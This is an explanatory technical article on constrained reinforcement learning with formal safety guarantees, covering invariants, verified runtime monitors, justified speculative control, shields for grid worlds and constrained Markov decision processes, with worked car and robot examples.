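# Constrained learning with formal safety guarantees: how it works, what it assumes and where the assumptions fail

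## What it means to learn under a safety constraint

In constrained learning, a system improves its behaviour by trial and error while staying within limits that engineers derive from a safety requirement. Most constrained learning methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent, or learner) tries actions, observes the results and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no protection against harmful trials. An agent might have to crash to learn that crashing is bad, which may be tolerable in a simulator but not on a road. Constrained learning aims to prevent such trials, and in its strictest form it comes with a mathematical proof that they cannot happen, given certain assumptions about the world.

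### The basic concepts, with a car

In this invented example, a car drives straight towards a stopped obstacle at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h). Every T = 0.5 s, its controller chooses either to accelerate at A = 2 m/s² or to brake at B = 6 m/s².

The *state* describes the situation at a given moment, here the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. An *action* is one of the options available to the learner, and a *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state. After each step the learner receives a *reward*, a number that might reflect progress along the road or the comfort of the ride. The learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight than earlier ones.

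An *environment model* describes which states can follow from each state and action, with or without probabilities. For the car, the model consists of the equations of motion. Half a second of acceleration shrinks the gap by vT + AT²/2 and raises the speed to v + AT. Many reinforcement learning algorithms need no such model and estimate the value of each action directly from experience. A proof of safety, however, makes a claim about the future, so it needs some assumption about what can happen.

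The *safety specification* formally states what must not happen, or how often it may happen. For the car, it states that the gap never reaches zero. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines a "never" requirement as one where every sequence of events that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can repair the violation. "The car never touches the obstacle" meets this definition, but "the car eventually arrives" does not, since the car could always still arrive later. A specification can also concern sequences of events, as in the paper's example of a water tank whose valve, once switched, must stay in position for three seconds.

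According to the survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most research on safe reinforcement learning treats safety as part of the objective. A designer might, for example, add a large penalty for crashing to the reward instead of writing a separate specification. The agent can then still explore every state and action, including dangerous ones, and a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the penalty.

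### Never, rarely, or within a budget

Safety requirements differ in what they forbid, and much confusion comes from reading a guarantee of one kind as if it were a guarantee of another. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven formulations in common use. For most purposes three are enough:

- **No violation ever.** Every state that the system reaches is safe, at every step.
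- **A limit on the probability of violation.** P(some state in the run is unsafe) ≤ δ, where δ might be one in a thousand.
- **A limit on expected cost.** Each step has a cost c, and the expected sum of the costs over a run stays within a budget d: E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_H] ≤ d, often with a discount on later costs.

The expected-cost requirement limits only the average cost, so policies with different patterns of violation can satisfy it. Suppose the cost is the number of seconds a car spends too close to other vehicles, and the budget is one second per trip. A policy that spends one second too close on every trip complies. So does a policy that keeps its distance on 99 trips out of 100 and spends 100 seconds too close on the remaining one. A 2% limit on the probability of getting too close during a trip would allow the second policy but reject the first.

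The probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. This is an instance of Boole's inequality, which Wachi and colleagues use to relate the two formulations. A budget of 0.01 expected unsafe steps per run therefore keeps the probability of violation at or below 1%. But a low probability of violation does not guarantee a low expected number of unsafe steps. The rare long breach has a probability of only 1%, yet the expected time in violation is a full second.

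Nathan Fulton and André Platzer, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, argue in *Safe AI for CPS* (2018) that analysis of a "never" requirement must consider everything that can happen, not just what is likely. In their example, a car subject to random disturbances makes 100 decisions in 50 seconds. If a disturbance has an independent 5% chance of occurring at each decision, the car has a 99.4% chance of meeting it at least once in that time. For a "never" requirement, the environment model can leave out probabilities as long as it includes every possible successor state. A limit on probability or expected cost needs the probabilities as well, or some statistical substitute.

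The appropriate requirement depends mostly on how much harm a single violation would do. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where one breach is catastrophic, such as collisions, attitude limits in aerospace or voltage limits in power systems. Hard constraints require accurate models and a tolerance for cautious behaviour. The same review finds soft constraints suitable for exploration in simulation, for limits that express preferences, and for breaches from which the system can recover, such as going slightly too fast. "Soft" is a loose term. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) uses it for the weakest of three levels of safety, below hard and probabilistic constraints, while the 2025 review applies it both to plain penalties in the reward and to methods that aim at a definite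 cost budget.

### Safe while learning, or safe once trained

A safety guarantee can cover the training period, the resulting policy, or both. Alshiekh and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as requiring the system to satisfy the specification during both learning and execution. Many algorithms offer weaker guarantees. In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, the methods with a guarantee only after convergence mostly limit a cost summed over the run, whereas the methods with a guarantee during training typically impose a limit at every step. When an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data, training is trivially safe because the agent does not touch the real environment, so only the finished policy needs a guarantee.

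For an agent that trains in a simulator, safety of the finished policy may be all that matters. A car that goes on learning in traffic needs both, and neither property implies the other. In experiments with small grid worlds, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared agents with and without a shield, a component that blocks or replaces actions which could lead to a violation. In a world with lava to avoid, the unshielded agent settled at a reasonable reward and yet kept violating the safety requirement throughout training. A good reward curve is thus poor evidence of safety. (The shielded agents had a small number of violations too, so the result is not an instance of "never".)

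Training can also be safe without producing a policy that is safe on its own. If a shield corrects the agent's choices only after the agent has made them, the two together are safe during training, but the agent may never learn to avoid the bad choices itself. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that such a shield has to stay in place after training, because the final policy may still include unsafe choices.

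### The guarantee and its premises

How does one show that a learner will never violate the specification, whatever it tries? The car gives the pattern.

From speed v, a car that brakes at rate B needs v²/(2B) to stop. At 20 m/s this is 400/12 = 33.3 m, so a car with a smaller gap than that is already lost, even though nothing has happened yet. A gap of 33.3 m is not enough to justify acceleration, however, because the controller cannot revise its decision for half a second. During that time the car covers vT + AT²/2 = 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s, and from 21 m/s it needs 441/12 = 36.75 m to stop. The gap needed to accelerate for one more interval is therefore

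vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) = 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 = 47.0 m.

The car may accelerate or brake when it is more than 47.0 m from the obstacle, but may only brake between 33.3 m and 47.0 m. The formula is the one Fulton and Platzer use for a car approaching an obstacle, with their disturbance term set to zero.

The rule works because it preserves an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every permitted step and implies safety. Here the invariant is that the gap exceeds the current stopping distance, v²/(2B). Acceleration preserves it because the 47.0 m test checks that the condition will still hold half a second later. Braking preserves it because the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. The invariant implies safety because a car whose gap exceeds its stopping distance has not hit anything.

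The general guarantee is that if the learner starts in a safe state, the environment model is accurate and the learner takes only certified actions, then every state it reaches is safe. The proof is by induction. The first state satisfies the invariant. According to the model, a certified action taken in any state that satisfies the invariant leads only to states that also satisfy it. Because the model is accurate, the real next state is one of those the model allows. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) proves a theorem of this form for systems that combine software decisions with continuous physical motion. The argument doesn't depend on the reward or on how the agent learns, so the guarantee applies equally to an expert agent and to an untrained one that picks certified actions at random.

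A "safe start" must satisfy the invariant. A car doing 20 m/s at 20 m from the obstacle has not crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. There must also be at least one certified action in every state that the system can reach; for the car, that action is always braking. The model counts as accurate if it allows every transition that the real environment can produce, even if it also allows others. For example, the water tank model of Alshiekh and colleagues specifies only that the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second and that the inflow is between 1 and 2 when the valve is open, so nobody has to know the actual flow. A wider range makes the accuracy premise easier to satisfy but rules out more actions.

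If the real environment behaves in a way the model doesn't allow, the conclusion no longer follows. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the system can break the specification only after the environment has departed from the model. For the car, brakes that deliver less than 6 m/s² would be such a departure.

### Why learn when the model is already accurate

Learning is useful even with an accurate model and a proof, because the proof certifies a set of safe actions in each state but doesn't identify the best one. At a gap of 100 m, the car may accelerate or brake. Braking at once is safe, but it stops the car almost 67 m short of the obstacle, which is useless for most purposes. The model may also omit what the designer wants to optimise. The water tank's safety model covers the water level but not the heater's energy use, which depends on the level in some unknown way and has to be learned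 from experience.

A learner can satisfy a safety proof and still perform its task badly. In a simulation of adaptive cruise control, Fulton and Platzer trained a car to follow another without hitting it or losing it, then tested the learned policy from each of 12,848 starting states. The constrained learner chose only among actions that a proof had certified. Its policy never crashed, but after 1,000 training steps it lost the leading car from 12,559 starting states and followed steadily from only 289. After 100,000 steps it followed steadily from 473, still under 4% of the total. The same learning algorithm without the constraint crashed from 10,492 starting states after 100,000 steps and followed steadily from 72. The proof explains why the constrained policy never crashed, while further learning produced the modest improvement in following. The simulation was coarse, the learning algorithm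 was very simple, and Fulton and Platzer call their experiments preliminary, so the figures are better evidence of what the proof and the learning each contribute than of how well such learners can perform.

### The assumption of a single correct model

The idea that these methods share a limitation as well as a technique comes from Fulton and Platzer's *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They wrote that existing formal methods for learning assume a single accurate environment model with a given specification, and aim to learn an efficient policy that respects that specification. They considered this necessary but not sufficient. A self-driving car performs many subtasks in many environments and meets situations its designers did not anticipate, so it may be impossible to write one reliable model in advance. They proposed learning with several candidate models at once.

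They meant four lines of work. "Justified speculative control", their own method from 2018, restricts the learner to actions proven safe for as long as observations fit the model. "Shielding" is the approach of Alshiekh and colleagues. "Logically constrained learning" refers to *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2018), which turns a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, into a reward. For "constrained Bayesian optimisation" they cited *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018), which is about checking controllers.

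The description fits the first two of these well and the others less so. Hasanbeig and colleagues present their algorithm as model-free, meaning that it starts without knowledge of the transitions or their probabilities. Its guarantee is about the finished policy, which satisfies the specification with the highest probability that the environment permits, though that probability may be low. Under their definition, a policy "satisfies" a specification if its probability of doing so is above zero, which is much weaker than a guarantee that nothing bad happens during training. Fulton and Platzer do allow for some variety when they write that the environment model in such work may be implicit. Still, it seems more accurate to say that the single-model assumption belongs to guarantees of the "never" type that hold from the first step of learning, and that methods without the assumption have usually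 given up part of that guarantee.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* that traditional shielding needs a complete model of the environment for its long-term guarantees. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a narrower and probably fairer version of this requirement, in which the designer needs to know only the dynamics relevant to safety. Both papers try to relax the requirement. The robust method replaces each unknown transition probability with a learned range that contains the true value with high confidence, so the accuracy of the model is itself probabilistic.

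## Verified controllers, runtime monitors and shields

A few lines of algebra were enough to show that a car doing 20 m/s needs a gap of 47.0 m before it may accelerate. Real controllers need longer proofs, and a learner needs the result in a form it can check at every step. Fulton and Platzer use *differential dynamic logic*, a formal language for systems in which software makes decisions at intervals and the physical state changes continuously in between. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof, and a companion method, ModelPlex, then turns the proven formula into tests that run alongside the learner.

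### From a proof to a filter on actions

The safety claim has this form:

`init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe`

For the car, the symbols mean the following.

- `init` is the condition at the start: the gap exceeds the stopping distance, v²/(2B).
- `→` means "if … then".
- `[ … ]` means "after every possible run of the program inside".
- `ctrl` lists the permitted decisions: brake, or accelerate if the gap is large enough. It leaves the choice between them open, and the learner makes that choice.
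- `;` means "and then".
- `plant` is the physics, written as differential equations. The gap shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate a, for any length of time up to T, and only while v ≥ 0, since a braking car stops rather than reverses.
- `*` means "any number of times, including none".
- `safe` is the condition to protect: the gap is above zero.

If the initial gap exceeds the car's stopping distance, the gap stays positive through any number of rounds of permitted decisions and physical motion. This also holds between decisions, because `plant` may stop at any moment up to T.

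Infinitely many runs can't be checked one at a time, so the proof relies on the invariant, which for the car is the same as `init`. The main step is to prove that one round of `ctrl; plant` preserves the invariant, since it then holds after any number of rounds. This step can take considerable work. Fulton and Platzer point out that no algorithm can settle every formula of this kind, so developers construct the proofs with a mixture of manual effort and automated search.

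*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) tests transitions instead of states while the car is moving. Given the state before a step and the state after it, the test checks whether at least one run of the model leads from the one to the other. Testing states would detect the problem too late. By the time `safe` fails, the car has hit the obstacle, and by the time the invariant fails, the gap is shorter than the stopping distance and no permitted action helps. The transition test initially involves choices and differential equations, which take too long to work through at runtime. The theorem prover therefore simplifies it beforehand, replacing the differential equations with their solutions where it can, until only arithmetic on the two states remains.

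Applied to `ctrl` alone, this gives the *controller monitor*, which tests a proposed action before the car carries it out:

(a = A and gap > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)) or a = −B

Applied to the whole round, it gives the *model monitor*, which tests what happened afterwards. Writing v⁺ and gap⁺ for the values observed after a time t, it requires that the action passed the controller monitor and that

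0 ≤ t ≤ T, v⁺ = v + at ≥ 0, and gap⁺ = gap − vt − at²/2.

Suppose the car brakes for half a second from 20 m/s. With the model's deceleration of 6 m/s², the predicted speed is 17 m/s and the predicted distance is 9.25 m. If the car is still doing 18 m/s, the brakes have delivered only 4 m/s². No run of the model matches that observation, so the monitor returns false.

If the model's equations allow no deviation, even a slight gust of wind would trigger the monitor, so the model needs some tolerance before the proof is done. Fulton and Platzer add a disturbance to the car's acceleration that can take any value within fixed bounds. If the bounds are ±1 m/s², any speed between 16.5 and 17.5 m/s can fit the model after half a second of braking. This tolerance makes the model more likely to be accurate, but the proof must then cover the weakest brakes and the strongest acceleration that the bounds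 allow. The gap the car needs before it can accelerate when travelling at 20 m/s therefore rises from 47.0 m to 56.6 m.

The model monitor can only detect a departure from the model after it has happened. Mitsch and Platzer add a *prediction monitor*, which checks before each action whether any deviation within a stated bound could break the invariant before the next decision. If so, a fail-safe controller takes over. Without some bound on the deviation, the real system could behave in any way, and no guarantee would be possible.

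### Justified speculative control, line by line

Fulton and Platzer's algorithm, justified speculative control, adds the controller monitor and the model monitor to an ordinary reinforcement learning loop. Their listing of it is 13 lines long.

- **Line 1** names the inputs: the initial state, the learning problem, the learner's own functions for choosing an action and updating its estimates, a test for the end of a run, and the two monitors.
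- **Lines 2 and 3** set both the previous and the current state to the initial state and record a "do nothing" action, so that the first model check passes.
- **Line 4** repeats everything below until the run ends.
- **Line 5** applies the model monitor to the last transition.
- **Line 6** applies if the monitor returned true. The learner chooses among the actions that the controller monitor accepts in the current state.
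- **Lines 7 and 8** apply if it returned false. The learner chooses among all actions.
- **Lines 9 and 10** store the current state as the previous one, carry out the action and observe the new state.
- **Line 11** updates the learner's estimates.

(As printed, line 5 passes the "do nothing" action to the monitor on every round. This is evidently a slip, as the formal definition later in the paper uses the action that the learner actually took.)

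By the safety theorem, every state the algorithm reaches satisfies `safe` if the formula `init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe` is valid and the model is accurate. Accurate here means that whenever `ctrl` permits an action in some state, `plant` permits the environment's response to it. With a known-safe fallback policy, Fulton and Platzer extend the result to the trained policy.

The induction is the same as for the car, except that each step must also preserve the claim that the last transition passed the model monitor. This claim holds at the start. As long as it holds, line 6 applies and the learner picks an action that `ctrl` permits. By the accuracy premise, the environment then follows a motion that `plant` permits, so the new transition also passes the monitor. Line 8 therefore never runs in an environment that fits the model.

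This argument needs a model monitor that accepts every transition the model allows. A ModelPlex monitor may reject some of these transitions if the prover takes certain shortcuts while deriving it, although a result of "true" remains trustworthy. In ModelPlex, such a false alarm does little harm because it only triggers the fail-safe action. In justified speculative control, it would release the learner from its constraint while the model was still correct. The theorem also assumes that the learner observes the state correctly, and the listing assumes that at least one certified action is always available.

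### After the model fails

Line 8 is the "speculative" part of the method, and the guarantee does not cover it. Fulton and Platzer lift the constraint there because, they argue, a model that has just been wrong no longer justifies calling some actions safe and others unsafe. On ice, for instance, full braking may be the wrong choice even though the proof certifies it. The risk is that the learner gains complete freedom when it knows least. Mitsch and Platzer respond to the same alarm by switching to the verified fail-safe action instead. That seems better for small, bounded deviations, because their prediction monitor can ensure in advance that the action will still work. Neither response has a safety proof for large deviations.

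The guarantee also does not return when the alarm stops. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 34 m, just above the stopping distance of 33.3 m, and an unmodelled event reduces the gap to 32 m without changing the speed. If the learner now brakes at the full 6 m/s², every later observation fits the model and every later action is certified, but the car still hits the obstacle at 4 m/s. When the model monitor returns true, it confirms only that the last step fit the model. The induction also requires the invariant to hold, and the unmodelled event broke it.

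Fulton and Platzer ran three experiments in their simulated cruise control. In the last two, the environment departed from the model. The state consists of the distance between the two cars and their relative speed, and the following car can speed up, slow down or hold its relative speed. The learner uses Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table estimating the total discounted reward that follows from taking each action in each state. In the first experiment, where the model was accurate, Fulton and Platzer left out starting states from which even full braking ends in a crash.

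For the second experiment, they introduced an error into the simulator that, with a probability of 5%, changed the distance between the cars by −2 units in a way the model does not allow. The table shows the number of starting states with each outcome for the learned policies in both experiments.

| Position errors | Training steps | Constrained: crash | Constrained: falls behind | Constrained: steady | Ordinary: crash | Ordinary: falls behind | Ordinary: steady |
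|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 12,559 | 289 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| None | 10,000 | 0 | 12,538 | 310 | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| None | 100,000 | 0 | 12,375 | 473 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 3 | 12,539 | 306 | 10,950 | 1,745 | 153 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 7 | 12,502 | 339 | 10,546 | 2,215 | 87 |
| 5% | 100,000 | 5 | 12,359 | 484 | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The contrast with ordinary Q-learning is less informative than it looks, because the ordinary learner hardly learned anything. It crashed from over 80% of starting states after 1,000 steps and still did so after 100,000. A competent unconstrained learner would presumably crash much less often, though without a proof of safety. In Fulton and Platzer's figures, the constrained learner fell behind from more states than the ordinary one (12,559 against 2,162 after 1,000 steps), although they write that it fell behind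 from significantly fewer. The constrained learner did follow steadily from more states.

With position errors, the constrained policy crashed from 3 to 7 starting states, and Fulton and Platzer attribute all of these crashes to the injected faults. They report fewer than 10 crashes out of 20,000 possible starting states, but the outcomes in each row total 12,848. The hopeless starting states that they left out may explain the difference. The crash rate is below 0.1% either way, which is surprisingly low for an algorithm with no guarantee under these conditions. Part of the explanation may be that the constrained policy lost the leader from more than 96% of starting states, since an error of two units is unlikely to cause a crash when the follower is far behind.

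The third experiment changed what the learner does after the model fails. In the modified version, its reward during speculation depends on how far the observed state is from the model's prediction, so that it learns to steer back to situations the model describes. At an error rate of 5%, the original algorithm crashed from 3 starting states and the modified one from 2. At 25% the counts were 18 and 16, and at 50% they were 41 and 34. The idea is sensible, although predictable situations are not necessarily safe. The differences are small, and the paper gives one count per condition with no measure of variation between runs.

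### Shields: safety as a game

Differential dynamic logic describes continuous motion exactly, but its proofs need human help. With shielding, the designer instead supplies a finite, simplified description of the environment (an *abstraction*), and a program computes the filter automatically.

In a small invented example, a robot on a grid can move up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it bumps into the edge.

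| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 floor | T2 floor | T3 floor | T4 goal |
| B1 floor | B2 ice | B3 ice | B4 lava |

On floor, the robot moves as commanded. On ice, it may move as commanded or slide one cell to the right regardless of the command. The safety specification requires that it never enter B4.

The computation treats this as a game in which the environment decides every slide and tries to force a violation. It starts with all the cells that are not lava and removes those from which the robot cannot be sure of staying safe. It removes B3 because every action there may end in a slide into B4. It then removes B2, although B2 is two cells away from the lava, because every action there may end in a slide into B3. Each remaining cell has at least one action that is certain to lead to another remaining cell, so the elimination stops. These five cells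 (T1 to T4 and B1) form the *winning region*. The shield permits exactly those actions that are certain to keep the robot inside this region, so it forbids moving right from B1 and moving down from T2, T3 or T4. The robot can still reach the goal along the top row.

If the ice were slippery only one time in a thousand, the shield would be the same.

Alshiekh and colleagues carry out this computation on pairs of states. One state tracks the environment, and the other tracks the system's progress through the specification, which is necessary when the specification concerns sequences of events. In their water tank example, with its three-second rule for the valve, the second state records how long ago the valve last switched. The resulting game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because an open valve may add 2 litres per second for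 three seconds while nothing flows out, which would bring the level to the edge of the 100-litre capacity.

They prove that the shield is correct, provided the environment conforms to the abstraction, and that it satisfies *minimal interference*. This means the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. A cruder abstraction admits more such environments, so the shield blocks more actions. For example, if the designer of the grid did not know which cells were icy and marked the top row as ice too, with slides in any direction, the shield would have to treat T4 as a losing cell.

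In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the system wins the game if the environment departs from the abstraction, because the system only has to work in environments that fit it. Every action is acceptable once the game is won, so the shield blocks nothing from then on. Line 8 of justified speculative control has the same effect, although Alshiekh and colleagues do not present the shield's behavior as a decision to speculate. Dynamic shields, as in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), start without a given model.

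### Before or after the learner chooses

A *preemptive* shield restricts the learner to a list of safe actions at each step, before it chooses one. This is equivalent to learning in a different environment where the other actions don't exist. A *post-posed* shield checks the action after the learner has chosen it and replaces it if it is unsafe. This works even with a finished policy that can't be retrained, and the learner needs no information about the shield.

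When a shield replaces unsafe actions instead of giving the learner a list of safe ones, it is unclear which action should get credit for the outcome. Suppose the learner proposes moving down into lava and the shield moves it right instead. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. The learner can record a penalty for moving down, or it can credit moving down with the reward that moving right earned. They also let the learner rank several actions, of which the shield executes the first safe one, so that the learner can update several estimates after a single step.

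These details affected performance in the experiments. In a grid world of 15 by 9 cells with a moving opponent, only the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path. Learners that proposed one action at a time, or that received penalties for corrected proposals, found only a longer one. Computing the shield took 0.6 seconds. In a second grid world, of 9 by 9 cells, the robot could stand on a bomb for at most two consecutive steps. As in the first, only the unshielded learners incurred the negative rewards that mark a violation.

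In another test, a simulated car learned to drive around a block using a neural network instead of a table. The unshielded version was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded one learned faster and never crashed. In the water tank test, learners with and without a shield both found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it sooner. In the video game *Seaquest*, the shield enforced two rules about when a submarine may surface and made no difference to the score. The learner received only the screen pixels, but the shield read depth, oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator.

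That last arrangement and the abstractions are both convenient but hard to reproduce outside a simulator. The grid-world shields used exact descriptions of the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* goes further with a tool that generates the model from the grid world's code, so the user need not write or even inspect it. The tool computes the shield once, before training. This solves the accuracy problem for environments that are themselves programs, but not for physical environments such as roads, which have no source code.

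### Building the requirement into the learning problem

Hasanbeig and colleagues' logically constrained learning handles a temporal requirement without a filter. It uses linear temporal logic, whose formulas combine ordinary statements with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In the grid, a designer might require "always avoid lava, and eventually reach the goal". A shield can enforce only the first half, so a robot that moves back and forth between T1 and B1 forever satisfies the shield without ever reaching the goal.

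The method translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress as events occur. This requirement needs only three states: still on the way, arrived, and failed. The learner's state combines the robot's cell with the automaton's state, and the learner receives reward when the automaton reaches an accepting state, here "arrived". By maximising this reward, the learner also searches for a policy that satisfies the formula.

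A straightforward translation of a requirement can produce an automaton that allows several next states for the same event, which leaves the value of a policy poorly defined. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019) therefore uses a *limit-deterministic Büchi automaton*, which allows such choices only in an initial part and is deterministic after that. It accepts an endless run if the run keeps returning to accepting states. Every formula of linear temporal logic has such an automaton, according to *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023), so the method can handle more than "never" requirements.

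The method aims to maximize the probability of satisfying the formula, which *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020) defines for a given starting state and policy. Suppose the robot is on B2 and the ice makes it slide 10% of the time. No action there is certain to avoid the lava, so a shield would permit none. The logical learner can still find the best action, moving up, without being told the slide probability or that the cell is icy. The robot then fails only if it slides twice in a row, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so it satisfies the formula 99% of the time.

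But it has to find this out by sliding into the lava. A shielded robot that starts on B1 never slides into it, during training or afterwards, as long as the abstraction is right. The shield protects every step but needs a correct model first, whereas logically constrained learning covers a wider class of requirements but gives no guarantees about the training period. Fulton and Platzer object that the temporal logics used by both methods can't express continuous physical dynamics, which limits their use for systems like cars, though they accept that these logics concisely capture many constraints on discrete problems.

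### Whether a filter spoils performance

A common complaint about filters is that they make the learner worse at its task. The learner explores less, and a policy that does not account for the filter may keep proposing actions that the filter overrides, so the system jerks back and forth between the policy's actions and the filter's. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, a paper for a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues argue that this loss is avoidable. They prove that a policy trained without regard to the filter can reach the same long-run performance as the best policy that never violates the specification.

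Their theorem assumes a *perfect* filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action alone. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the system inside the largest set of states from which the system can stay safe forever. In the grid, this set is the winning region. The filter counts as part of the environment, so the learner proposes an action, the filter may change it, and the learner receives the reward for the executed action.

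The best return in the filtered environment equals the best return a safe policy can earn in the real one. A safe policy passes through the filter unchanged, so it earns the same return in both environments. Conversely, any policy combined with the filter is a safe policy, because only safe actions reach the real environment, and the combination earns the same return there as the original policy earns in the filtered environment. The theorem states this result in approximate form. If a policy is within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, then executing it through the same filter gives a return within ε of the best safe return.

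Alshiekh and colleagues had already argued that any algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges with a shield, provided the learner sees the shield's state and the shield replaces actions according to a fixed rule. Oh and colleagues add a proof that the resulting policy is the best safe policy, and their proof also covers environments with continuous states.

The conditions are demanding:

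- The filter is perfect, and it does not change over time.
- Every training run starts in the safe set.
- The environment's dynamics and rewards do not change over time, and rewards are bounded.
- The learning algorithm would converge in an ordinary environment of this kind.
- The same filter stays in place when the policy goes into use.

The first condition excludes most filters that engineers build. Suppose the car's real brakes deliver 8 m/s², but the designer cautiously assumes 6. A filter using the true figure would let the car, travelling at 20 m/s, accelerate whenever the gap exceeded 37.8 m. The designer's filter forbids this below 47.0 m, and no amount of training can change that. An accurate model is enough for safety, but the theorem's guarantee of the best safe performance also requires that the model not allow too much behaviour.

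The theorem also does not cover penalties for overridden proposals, since they change the reward that the learner maximises. This is consistent with the grid-world result, in which penalised learners ended up taking a longer path. The theorem describes only the limit of training, not how long the learner takes to reach it.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated wheeled robot in Safety Gymnasium, a set of robot tasks. One task was to reach a goal without touching pillars or walls, and the other was to circle quickly inside a walled square. They trained a neural network to estimate which states are safe, together with a fallback policy, because the exact method for computing a perfect filter fails beyond about six continuous dimensions and these tasks have more than 40. They built two filters from the network and the policy. One relies on the network's estimate. The other simulates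 the proposed action followed by the fallback, and permits the action only if the simulated robot reaches a known safe state, such as a standstill, within a fixed time.

The simulating filter had no violations in either task over five training runs with different random seeds. The filter that relied on the network had some, though fewer than either of the two unfiltered comparison methods. One of these was a standard algorithm whose runs ended at a violation, and the other limited expected cost. Final performance with either filter matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods, and in the circling task the simulating filter led to faster learning and a higher return. According to the paper, this is probably because pursuing speed along the circle leads an unfiltered learner into the wall, so the filter prevents a lot of wasted exploration. The effect was smaller in the goal task, where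 the direct route is often clear.

Neither filter meets the theorem's definition of perfect, so these results do not test the theorem. They suggest that an imperfect filter need not reduce performance much, at least in simulated tasks where the robot can stop at any time and the filter can run the simulator forward. The complaint about lost performance still holds for filters that are far more cautious than the real environment requires.

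## Limits on expected cost: constrained decision processes and constrained statistical learning

A limit on expected cost applies to the whole policy, whereas monitors and shields check one action at a time. The limit is therefore much easier to optimise for, but it gives a weaker guarantee for any particular trip.

### The problem and its linear programme

The usual formal setting is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a probability P(s′|s,a) for each possible next state, a reward r(s,a), a distribution ρ of starting states and a discount factor γ below 1, which gives later rewards less weight. A CMDP adds a cost c(s,a) for each step and a cost budget d. The task is to find the policy π that maximises

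J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)], subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ)] ≤ d.

A policy that meets the budget is *feasible*. There can also be several costs, each with its own budget.

When the states and actions are finite and the environment model is known, a linear programme solves the problem exactly. Its variables are *state-action frequencies*. The frequency x(s,a) is the share of discounted time that the system spends in state s taking action a:

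x(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The return is Σ x(s,a) r(s,a) / (1−γ), and the expected cost has the same form, so both are linear in x. The frequencies must also fit the dynamics. For every state s,

Σₐ x(s,a) = (1−γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′),

where the last sum runs over all previous states and actions. In words, the time spent in a state equals the share of runs that start there plus the flow from elsewhere. Once a solver has found the best frequencies, the policy follows by division: in state s, take action a with probability x(s,a) / Σₐ x(s,a).

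Eitan Altman set out this theory in his 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026), he established that a finite CMDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, although it may have to choose actions at random. The linear programme is of limited practical use because it requires exact knowledge of the dynamics and costs and because, according to *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024), its many constraints make it computationally challenging even for small problems.

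### Two routes and a price on cost

Suppose a car can take a fast route with reward 10 or a slow route with reward 6. The cost is the number of minutes it spends too close to other vehicles, which is 1 on the fast route and 0 on the slow one. The budget is 0.2.

If the car takes the fast route with probability p, its expected return is 10p + 6(1−p) = 6 + 4p and its expected cost is p. With a budget of 0.2, the best choice is therefore p = 0.2, which gives an expected return of 6.8. No deterministic policy achieves this, because always taking the fast route has an expected cost of five times the budget and always taking the slow route returns only 6. Kushwaha and colleagues connect randomisation with multiple constraints, but here one constraint is enough. The example also shows that the best policy uses the whole budget when a higher expected cost allows a higher return.

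For problems too large for a linear programme, most methods turn the constraint into a penalty. The *Lagrangian* is

L(π,λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),

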